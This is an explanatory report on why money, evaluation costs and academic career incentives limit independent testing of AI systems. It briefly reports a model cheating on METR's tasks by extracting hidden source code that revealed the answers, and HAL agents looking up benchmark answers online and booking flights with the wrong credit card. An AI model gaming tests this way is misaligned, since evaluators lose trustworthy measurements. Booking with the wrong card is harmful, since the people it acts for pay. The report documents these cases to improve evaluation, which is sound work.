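# How Funding and Career Incentives Limit Independent Evaluation of AI Systems

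## What is independent evaluation of AI, and who does it?

Independent evaluation of AI is the empirical testing of an AI system by people who are free to choose their methods and publish their findings, without undue influence from the system's developer (the company or group that built it) or from whoever supplies the testers' resources. Developers also test their own systems, and often publish some of the results alongside a new model in a document called a system card. But regulators deciding whether a model is dangerous, and businesses deciding whether to buy it, have reason to want evidence that doesn't come from the developer. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on outside checks, estimates that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

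### The main forms of evaluation

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" to mean any empirical assessment of what an AI system can do, how safe it is and what risks it carries. This covers at least four quite different activities.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. The nonprofit METR uses a suite of software tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through the suite, the model cheated on some tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them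 gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR declined to treat any of the three as a robust measurement. Even with a fixed scoring rule, results can depend on the evaluator's judgement, so it matters who the evaluator is.

In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to make a system do what its safeguards should prevent. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have tested OpenAI's safeguards against the use of its models to help make biological weapons. OpenAI's own account, *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, credits their work with concrete improvements to the company's systems.

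A human-subject study measures what people do with and without an AI system, rather than the system's answers alone. In a randomised controlled trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI tools than without them. The tools dated from early 2025, so the figure may not apply to current models. But researchers can use this method to measure whether a capable system helps the person using it, which they can't do with a benchmark.

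Finally, an evaluator can audit a company's safety practices, examining the company as well as its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot in which several AI companies let METR assess the risks from their internal use of AI. Part of the evidence came from a questionnaire that METR gave the companies. It helped METR assess whether a developer would notice and contain a system that misbehaved inside the company, which benchmark scores can't show.

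Such results may not carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to be sure a result means much outside the test's settings. Mallen still thinks the findings can be very meaningful, and evaluators generally seem to hold both views.

### Who runs the tests

A developer that tests its own model has better access than anyone else, but also more to lose from a bad result. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, criticize AI companies for having so far set their own rules and evaluated their own work. A company can also hire a contractor for outside expertise, but the company chooses and pays the contractor and usually has a large say in what the contractor tests and what the public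 can read. A fully independent evaluator decides what to study without asking the developer and takes no fee from it.

People in the field call anyone outside the developer a "third-party evaluator", whether or not the developer pays them or grants them special access, so a third-party evaluation is not always independent. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's safety. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group for developers of the most capable models, gives a similar account and adds that outsiders bring independent methods and extra expertise. Checking a company's claims is useful, but an outsider who was free to choose what to evaluate might not have started from those claims.

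Many evaluators do some work with AI developers and some without them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels each model evaluation either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of the six that METR lists between April 2025 and September 2026, five are partnerships. The exception covers DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator needs the developer's agreement to test a closed model before release or to examine anything beyond its public answers.

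The evaluators themselves work in several kinds of institution:

- **University groups** mostly build and publish benchmarks. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs HELM, a framework that scores many language models on many measures under the same conditions. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, count it among the benchmarks that shaped later research.
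- **Nonprofits** include METR, which concentrates on AI agents and loss of control, and SecureBio, which tests what models know and will reveal about biology. METR lives on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it does use large amounts of free model access that they provide.
- **Firms** sell evaluation as a service. The consultancy Accenture entered the field in September 2026 with a team embedded inside Anthropic.
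- **Government institutes** test models for the state. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of them, founded in November 2024, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

### What independence requires

Independence depends on more than who funds an evaluation. Adan and colleagues set three conditions, all of which they consider necessary. First, evaluators must be free to use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and to communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever provides their computers, model access or money. Second, they must be able to run and repeat the tests. Third, their institution must last long enough to keep assessing systems over time, since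 developers keep replacing the models.

An evaluator can easily have one of these without the others. AfroBench's team controlled the design of the benchmark, which covers 64 African languages, but ran the models on free credits from two providers. Each provider's credits had an expiry date, so the team had freedom but no assurance that it could repeat the evaluation on later models. Kenya's AI Safety Institute is nearly the reverse case, with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. In a 2025 joint exercise of the international network, its researchers wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and prepared data in Kiswahili. According to public records, however, the lead institutes ran those tests, and the records show no dedicated computing power in Kenya for running them.

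In a third case, METR had the skill and staff to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tested the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. METR reports an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions as a result. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Evaluators can negotiate such terms. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR obtained agreements that gave the companies no right to approve the industry-level publication.

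Most of the evidence that these conditions matter comes from a small set of cases. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, coding who controlled each project's design and who controlled its resources. No project whose team controlled only the design was rated above partial independence. Only two projects were rated high, a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African study of sentiment analysis, and in both the team controlled design and resources. The researchers acknowledge that some of this result follows from their definitions, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. They also drew the cases from public documents, which may omit who did what.

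But poverty does not fully explain the pattern. Canada, a rich member of the international network, has no documented role in running models in any of the three published joint exercises either. None of the twelve projects had a lasting arrangement that combined its own computing power, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. They ran on project funding, which pays for one study of limited length, and lacked standing funding, which is multi-year money for a permanent team and its equipment.

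Evaluators have tried to write some of these requirements down. In 2025, Conrad Stosz and colleagues published AEF-1 for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. This standard sets "minimum operating conditions" for independent third-party evaluations. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally they can also examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time, which under the standard often means at least 20 business days. They must also control the scope and methods of the work and how its results are presented. As Dave and colleagues summarise them, the standard's provisions on conflicts of interest cover pay that depends on the outcome and when a conflicted evaluator should step aside.

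SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters, to see what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards. It refuses any funding that depends on its results. Developers see a report before publication and can mark confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove a finding because it is unflattering. SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment, and it discloses whether it has taken money. An evaluator can therefore follow AEF-1 and still accept a developer's payment, provided the payment gives the developer no influence over the result.

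Adoption of AEF-1 is voluntary, and an evaluator can't make a developer provide the conditions it requires. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for a pre-release assessment of OpenAI's Astra model. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but then got only four days, according to the disclosure that NPR describes. The standard let outsiders know about the shortfall, so they could discount the findings accordingly, but it didn't guarantee an adequate test. AEF-1 also applies to one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could meet every condition this year and have no money to test next year's model.

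### Why the market may supply too little

A published evaluation fits economists' definition of a public good well, because one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and it is hard to keep non-payers from using it. Dave and colleagues describe evaluation as shared measurement infrastructure that developers use to assess themselves, consumers to choose products, funders to allocate money and regulators to decide when to intervene. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists similar beneficiaries and recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to repeat the work where feasible, which spreads the benefit further.

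A benefit spread this widely gives no single beneficiary much reason to pay. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a careful test of a medical chatbot costs $200,000, and that knowing the result would save each of 1,000 hospitals $1,000. The test is worth $1 million in total, five times its cost, but no hospital will spend $200,000 to save $1,000. In general, a test is worth running when the combined benefit to all users exceeds the cost, but a lone buyer will pay only when its own benefit exceeds the cost. The hospitals could split the cost, but each does best if the others pay and it reads the report for free.

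Some parties have private reasons to pay for evaluation. A large customer can commission a test but keep the result to itself, so the public learns nothing. A developer benefits from a favourable result, and OpenAI says it invites outside experts partly to foster trust. A developer gains much less from an unfavourable result, so it will probably spend less on looking for problems than the public would want. Governments can also create demand by law. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, from 2028. Elsewhere in the United States, according to Kalkar and colleagues, outside evaluation mostly happens when a developer opts in or commissions it.

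The argument so far rests on economic theory, which predicts a shortfall but not its size. The closest thing to direct testimony comes from Tech Policy Press. Its *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* says that demand for independent assessments is growing without a suitable way to fund them, and that philanthropic funding has been unpredictable and insufficient. The theory still allows for some evaluation without a buyer. Stanford gives away HELM's results, and the AfroBench team published its own without a buyer too.

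Academic researchers routinely produce public goods because universities reward them with jobs and reputation and funders cover the costs. If buyers won't pay for independent evaluation, it has to rely on the same arrangements. But academic careers may reward other kinds of work, the people who run the tests may earn too little to stay or to take the necessary care, and grants may be scarce or tied to a narrow set of questions.

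## What does a careful evaluation cost?

An evaluation can cost about a hundred dollars or several hundred thousand, depending on what the model has to do and how precise the result has to be. Someone has to write the tasks and check that they work. The evaluator pays for model use, usually by the token (a chunk of text, often part of a word), and pays again for every repeated run. Some studies also need people to take part or grade answers. Engineers build the software that runs the tests and have to keep repairing it as models and tests change.

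Plain question-and-answer tests are among the cheaper evaluations. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test bank covering 84 book chapters. Running it on six commercial models cost $129.90, including the fee for another model that graded the answers. Tests of agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, cost far more.

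### Model use

The bill for model use is a simple product:

*cost of model use = models × tasks × runs per task × cost per attempt*

In 2022, Stanford's HELM team put 30 language models through 42 sets of questions. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which draws on work by the EvalEval Coalition, a research group, puts the total cost of the fees and computing time in the HELM paper at roughly $100,000. The fees for a single commercial model ranged from $85 to $10,926.

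The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led from Princeton, does a similar job for agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. That is only $1.84 per attempt, but most agents were run just once on each benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a similar total from the leaderboard's later records, about $46,000 for 242 agent runs.

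One run is a weak basis for judging an agent because agents perform inconsistently. Hugging Face notes that on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, success can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed on all eight of eight runs. At $40,000 per run, running all of HAL eight times would cost a projected total of roughly $320,000. HAL's team has paused tests of new models to work on reliability.

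Newer prices per attempt look similar. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected the June 2026 cost of running three frontier models once through each of five benchmarks, mostly in software engineering. The cheapest of the fifteen runs cost $64 and the most expensive $2,270. All fifteen cost about $11,500 in total, or $2.20 per attempt, and running each one eight times would cost about $92,000.

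Costs vary widely around these averages. Ndzomga found that each task on HAL's version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, cost from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the variation comes from the scaffold, the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and retries. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171.

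Models that reason at length before answering have made the most expensive evaluations cost more. In *Chi phí đánh giá các mô hình AI lý luận*, a Vietnamese news report based on one by TechCrunch, Huy Đức puts the cost of seven common benchmarks at $109 for GPT-4o and $2,767 for OpenAI's later o1, which wrote about eight times as many tokens. In June 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task in its index at $3.25 for Claude Fable 5 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. By September, it put the cost for Fable 5's successor at $3.76 per task.

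*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that any given AI ability gets cheaper after it first appears, but still estimates that thorough and timely evaluation could cost millions of dollars a year. Evaluators can save money by waiting for prices to fall, but not if they want to inform a decision about a new model.

In some tests the tokens are the smaller expense. When METR set agents to speed up the training of a small language model in 2026, computing for the agents' experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks its setup was inefficient. Hugging Face has compiled prices for several tests, including some of this kind:

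| Test | What one evaluation covers | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 software bugs | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent, 165 general-assistant tasks | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 research papers to reproduce | $9,500 |
| HAL | Nine models on nine benchmarks, one run each | $40,000 |

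Grading adds to the cost of PaperBench. Each reproduced paper costs about $400 in model fees and another $66 for an AI grader, and a stronger grader would cost about $830. Even with the $66 grader, comparing six models on the full benchmark with three runs each, a fairly ordinary design for a published study, would cost about $170,000.

### Tasks, engineering and upkeep

Published costs mostly cover computing and leave out the labour of writing tasks, which can be considerable. Kapoor explains in *Developing rigorous AI evaluation for trustworthy science and policy* that the team behind CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, first reproduced 90 papers by hand and wrote questions to verify each one. PaperBench's graders use 8,316 separate criteria.

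Checking an evaluation matters as much as writing it. In the original version of τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of them. HAL's team found that one of its own scaffolds for the same benchmark had leaked answers to the agents. The team had already spent a significant amount on those runs and had to discard the results.

The engineering for HAL was a large project in itself, involving more than 30 researchers. According to Kapoor and colleagues, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, and running its tasks one after another could take weeks more. The team built software that spreads the work over hundreds of rented machines and finishes in hours. Other groups can now use it for free, but building the first version required funding.

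Evaluations need upkeep after they are built. A change to OpenAI's programming interface disabled several of HAL's scaffolds, and some providers replace a model without announcing it or changing its name, so old and new scores may not describe the same system. Tests also need replacing as models improve. In its June 2026 update, Artificial Analysis replaced three benchmarks with harder versions and dropped a fourth because it no longer separated the leading models. Project funding ends with the study, so it can't cover this upkeep.

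### How many tasks are enough?

The number of tasks depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose one model would solve 50% of all tasks of some kind and another would solve 55%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a gap where none exists. Each model gets its own random set of independent tasks. The number of tasks per model is then

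*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560*

The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket adds the variances of the two models' pass-or-fail scores, which measure how much luck affects each result. The formula divides by the last term, the gap squared, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general version of this formula and recommends testing both models on the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for almost every model, so using the same set prevents one model from getting easier tasks by chance. It also lets the evaluator compare the models task by task.

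The middle bracket then becomes the variance of that difference. For pass-or-fail tasks, this is very nearly the share of tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't. If the two models' successes were independent, they would disagree on half the tasks, and the requirement would again be 1,560. Real models agree more often than that. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score. Here that variance is 0.25, so the models disagree on about a quarter of the tasks, and the requirement falls to about 780.

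Using a shared set of tasks instead of separate sets reduces the number of tasks the evaluator needs from 3,120 to 780, and the number of attempts from 3,120 to 1,560. At the $3.26 per task that Ndzomga gives as the median for HAL's software bugs, the 1,560 attempts would cost about $5,100. At $32 per task, they would cost about $50,000. Writing the tasks could easily cost more than running them. If each one took four hours to write and check at $100 an hour (both figures are invented), 780 tasks would cost $312,000.

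Many agent benchmarks have 100 tasks or fewer. If two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks once, the smallest gap between their scores that an evaluator can detect with 80% power is about 14 percentage points. If the real gap were five points, the usual significance test would detect it only about one time in six. With the 50 software bugs in HAL's version of SWE-bench Verified, the smallest detectable gap rises to about 20 points.

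A hundred tasks are still enough for some important purposes. They will almost always separate a model that scores 50% from one that scores 70%. They are also useful for showing that a behaviour exists. If a model does something dangerous on 3% of tasks, there is a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 independent tasks. But if the behaviour never appears in those 100 tasks, its rate could still be 3%, which may be far too high for a system with millions of users.

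Repeated runs help when tasks are scarce, because some of the noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. The evaluator pays for ten times as many attempts but writes no new questions, which is a good bargain at a few cents per attempt but not at $32. More repeats cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

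All of this assumes independent tasks, but benchmarks often contain groups of related ones, such as several questions about one passage of text. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the margin of error on a reading test called DROP. Evaluators often aren't this careful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40–60% too small. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed one public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant. The rankings may still be correct, but the evaluators hadn't collected enough data to know.

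### Human participants

Human-subject studies have the same statistical problem, and each observation costs much more. In METR's trial of AI tools, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks that took two hours on average, at $150 an hour. That comes to about 490 hours and $74,000. Each participant also spent up to five hours on calls, interviews and preparation, which would add at most $12,000 at the same rate.

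The pay alone is about $300 per task, more than 160 times HAL's average cost per attempt. That figure excludes most of the researchers' own work. They screened 51 applicants, trained each participant on a live call, and labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand in steps of about ten seconds.

Suppose a university group has a grant of $300,000 over three years (an illustrative figure, since grants vary a great deal). Paying METR's participants would use about three-quarters of one year's money, before any salaries. Detecting an effect half as large would require roughly four times as many tasks, which would raise participant pay to about $300,000, the whole grant.

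Lower pay makes a larger study possible. For its second study, METR recruited 57 programmers at $50 an hour. If each had worked as many hours as in the first study, they would have been paid about $88,000 in total, compared with $263,000 at the first study's rate. But the study had severe selection effects. The programmers and tasks missing from the experiment may have been the ones for which AI helped most, so METR couldn't treat the measured speedup as accurate and is changing the design. METR says that wider adoption of AI has made this kind of measurement harder, so an evaluator could pay for a full human-subject study today and still not get a usable estimate.

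### Which savings are sound?

Testing both models on the same tasks saves the most, because it gives a more precise comparison for less money. Using fewer tasks can also work very well for question-and-answer tests. Many questions in a large benchmark are so easy or so hard that nearly every model gets the same result, and dropping them barely changes the ranking. Hugging Face describes work by Perlitz and colleagues that cut the computing needed to run HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. tinyBenchmarks used 100 questions to estimate scores on a test of 14,000, with an error of about 2%.

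tinyBenchmarks uses the answers of earlier models to choose 100 questions that predict the score on the full test. Its result is therefore consistent with the arithmetic above, in which 100 tasks chosen at random couldn't separate 50% from 55%. Choosing questions this way requires many full runs, which somebody must already have paid for. The method also relies on the same questions being hard for new models as for old ones.

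The savings are much smaller for agents. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This removes 44–70% of the tasks, which makes a benchmark perhaps two or three times cheaper. The reduced set usually keeps agents in the right order, and the best selection methods ranked about 90% of pairs correctly even when the new agents used an unfamiliar scaffold. It is less reliable for predicting the scores themselves. Its predictions explained 90% of the variation in full scores under the easiest conditions, but only 65% with an unfamiliar scaffold. A company choosing between two agents may need only the ranking, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model can complete a dangerous task more than, say, a fifth of the time needs the score.

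Agent benchmarks are hard to shrink partly because they are already small. A question-and-answer test can go from thousands of questions to hundreds, but SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming problems, had only four in Ndzomga's middle range. Each remaining task also needs a full run of the agent.

Shi and colleagues try to shorten each run. Their software learns from the records of earlier agents to predict whether a run will succeed, and stops the run once the prediction is confident enough. In one case, an agent fixed a bug at step 23 and then spent another 22 steps testing. Across three benchmarks, the method saved 13–26% of steps, with 89–97% of its predictions correct, and changed each agent's score by one or two points on average. This seems reasonable for a team that tests its own agent every week, but less so for safety testing, where the evaluator may want to see the steps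 that the software would cut. HAL's team learned from complete records that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online and others had used the wrong credit card to book flights.

Limiting how many tokens an agent may use also saves money, but it can change the result. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models with between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. On several benchmarks, including one of advanced mathematics, scores kept rising well beyond the usual limit, and low limits hid more of newer models' abilities than of older models'. An evaluator with a small budget may therefore report that a model can't do something when it only ran out of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*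 warns that such underestimates matter more as agents get harder tasks and more autonomy.

Avoiding the problem is expensive. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.8 costs $5 per million input tokens, so an attempt that used the full limit of 30 million tokens would cost at least $150 before any discount for repeated text. The institute's main experiment included five attempts per task under each of two conditions, or nearly 24,000 attempts in total, although many would have stopped short of the limit. Even at that scale, it used at most 100 tasks per benchmark.

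The remaining option is to stop paying for the same test several times. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each run the same models on the same benchmark, and most publish only a final score. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks have saved together. The EvalEval Coalition has created a common format for sharing detailed results, and HAL publishes its complete logs.

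Sharing logs works best when the second user has the same question as the first. An agent's result is specific to one scaffold, token limit and model version, and changing any of them can make the old logs useless. Logs made by a developer also don't give outsiders an independent check on that developer's results.

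## Do academic careers reward careful evaluation?

A thorough evaluation takes a university group time as well as money, and the time may matter more to the researchers' careers. Universities hire and promote people largely on their published papers, and funders look at the same record. In computer science, the papers that count most appear at a few large conferences, whose reviewers tend to prefer new ideas to repeated or extended tests. So a researcher who spends six extra months checking a test may end up with fewer papers than a colleague who uses those months to write another one.

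As an invented example, if a quick evaluation takes three months and a careful one takes nine, a doctoral student can publish twelve quick papers or four careful ones in three years. The careful papers help the student's career more only if a hiring committee values each of them at more than three times a quick one. The ratio could easily be higher than three, since a more precise comparison needs many more tasks but doesn't produce an extra paper. A committee that read the papers closely might value the careful ones that much, but one that only counted papers would favor the student with twelve.

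Hiring committees seem to judge candidates at least partly by how many papers they have published. Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, traced 2,659 computer science professors in the United States and Canada who got their first assistant professorship between 1970 and 2011, and built a model of who got which job. The model's predictions improved most when it included the difference in prestige between the university that trained a candidate and the one that hired them. The number of papers the candidate had published, adjusted for subfield, came second.

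This count doesn't distinguish a careful paper from a sloppy one, so it can't show which a committee would choose. The data also cover only people who found a job, and end before the current AI boom. The weight of prestige suggests that a careful evaluator from a famous department has some protection. *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks* (2025) cites extensive research that found prestige and prominent collaborators affect hiring beyond a candidate's own output. Still, the number of papers a candidate needs has probably grown. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) found that publication rates in computer science had risen over 45 years, and that professors in more prestigious departments published more.

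### Two models of the incentive

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a general account of why rewarding people for what can be counted can have bad results. They consider an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. For example, critics of tying teachers' pay to pupils' test scores expect teachers to drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of lower quality.

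A simple version of their model, which leaves out the worker's dislike of risk, is

*payoff = fixed pay + a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)*

Here *t₁* is the effort a researcher puts into producing papers, and *t₂* is the effort put into checking them. The rewards for each unit of effort are *a₁* and *a₂*, and *C* is the personal cost of the total effort. An extra hour is equally burdensome on either task, so the researcher spends it on the one with the higher reward. If nobody can measure checking, *a₂* is zero, and even a small reward for papers leads the researcher to spend every hour on producing them. In practice, the incentive to neglect checking is weaker because researchers also care about being right and reviewers catch some errors.

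Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure performance on one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for time. Sometimes the employer does best to pay a fixed salary regardless of measurable output. They also show that giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people can help.

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) shows that research methods can get worse even if researchers, unlike the worker in the previous model, don't respond to incentives. Its computer model has 100 honest laboratories testing hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each lab has an effort level between 1 and 100. More effort lowers the lab's rate of false positives (results that seem to support a false hypothesis) but slows its work. Labs can publish all their new positive results but none of their new negative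 ones. At each step, an old lab closes and a new one opens. The new lab copies the methods of the most successful of ten randomly chosen labs, with occasional small changes, much as students of productive professors start labs of their own.

The labs start at an effort of 75, with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect. The model's formulas give this comparison between a lab at the starting level and one at the minimum:

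| | Effort of 75 | Effort of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| New studies per step | 0.63 | 1 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Studies with a publishable result | 12.5% | 68% |
| Papers per step | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Papers whose finding is false | 36% | 88% |

The careless lab publishes almost nine times as much as the careful one, so its methods spread. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulations, effort fell steadily and false findings came to dominate the literature. Replication slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Effort still collapsed when half of all studies were replications and each failed replication penalized the original lab by 100 times the reward for publishing the paper.

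Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error in how labs chose whether to replicate. Correcting the error did not change the main conclusion. In the corrected version, labs do almost nothing but replications for a period, because a careless replication is easy to publish, and then return to careless new work.

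How well the model fits AI evaluation depends on what conferences will publish. Most of the careless lab's advantage comes from false positives, and speed alone would give it only 1.6 times the output. The model therefore best fits papers claiming that a new method beats the old ones, since a poor test can produce more apparent wins. It fits benchmark papers less well, because researchers can often publish the scores whatever they are. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) went on to study what happens when labs can also publish negative results.

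Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, and it hadn't risen despite decades of advice to increase it. Their model predicts this, but it would also happen if researchers couldn't afford larger studies.

Reviewers could restore the balance by insisting on careful work, but they have little reason to spend the time. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews in 2026, or about four reviews per submission. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors and reviewers together. When reviewers judge by surface signs, work designed to get accepted benefits authors more than exploratory work does. As such work increases, careful reviewing takes more time, and more reviewers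 stop doing it. Under some conditions, a community can get stuck in this state because neither authors nor reviewers gain by changing on their own. The model uses illustrative numbers, so it shows that this could happen, not that it has happened at AI conferences.

### What researchers report

Some people in the field describe similar pressures. In *Make your next experiment a bit better*, Ehud Reiter recounts a series of talks asking language-technology researchers for more rigorous experiments. Listeners mostly agreed in principle but said it wasn't realistic, because rigorous experiments take a lot of work and most reviewers don't care about them. As a reviewer, Reiter has also objected to serious flaws in papers, including useless metrics and test data that a model may have seen in training. Authors usually replied that plenty of papers at ACL, a prestigious conference, had similar problems.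 If reviewers accept that defence, each flawed test they let through makes later ones easier to excuse.

In the December 2025 post *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, Reiter adds that academics have a strong motive to show their own systems scoring well, and know that their colleagues place little value on careful experiments. A reader of the earlier post had described hiring panels that would pick a doctoral student with nine "quick and dirty" papers over one with two very thorough papers.

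All of this is testimony from a critic with strong views and a sympathetic reader, neither of whom gives figures. *From Papers to Progress* (Cusati and Brown, 2026) offers some support from a neighbouring field. It analysed survey responses from 280 software engineering researchers, more than half of whom had at least ten years' experience. Respondents complained that reviewers were reluctant to accept replications and that the field put too much effort into pursuing novelty. One called replication "thankless volunteer work". These responses suggest that others share Reiter's view, but it is hard to tell how many, because the paper quotes individual comments without counting how many people agreed with them, and the respondents chose to take part.

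Reiter contrasts language technology with medicine. Some medical experiments are also flawed, but the medical researchers Reiter works with consider good, repeatable experiments essential. Reiter attributes part of this difference to how the fields publish. The ACL conferences accept more than 3,000 papers a year, while in medicine a few papers in a very selective journal can count for more than many papers elsewhere. One of the software engineers also pointed to medicine, where journals publish single cases because these add to knowledge over time.

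The contrast is probably real but easy to overstate. Medical researchers who choose to work with an expert on evaluation may care about rigour more than most. Smaldino and McElreath quote Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, complaining after a 2015 meeting on biomedical research that nobody has an incentive to be right.

Economics is a mixed case too. In *On Benchmarks*, Vivalt explains that economists and other social scientists have developed norms of preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and of sharing the data and code needed to repeat it. These norms make carelessness easier to detect. But Vivalt also says that researchers benefit from being the first to publish on a topic, and reasonably defends this on the grounds that the first study usually teaches people the most. The norms also don't guarantee that results can be reproduced. Cusati and Brown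 cite one project that could reproduce the results of only 22 of 67 economics papers.

### Can a benchmark make a career?

Academic careers do reward some kinds of evaluation. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, has a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, so people who build tests can earn the publications that committees count. *Impact, Attention, Influence* (2023), which studies datasets for self-driving cars, notes that some creators of successful datasets became professors, though they might have done so anyway.

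Citation data also count against the idea that evaluation is a poor career choice. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language-model safety benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same topics, all from the two years after ChatGPT's release. It found no significant difference in citations, but the benchmarks had more stars on GitHub, where programmers share code and star projects they like. An older study, *Examining Citations of Natural Language Processing Literature* (Mohammad, 2020), covered about 27,000 language-technology papers. Papers from shared tasks, in which many teams try their systems on the same problem, had more citations on average than papers from conferences outside the top tier.

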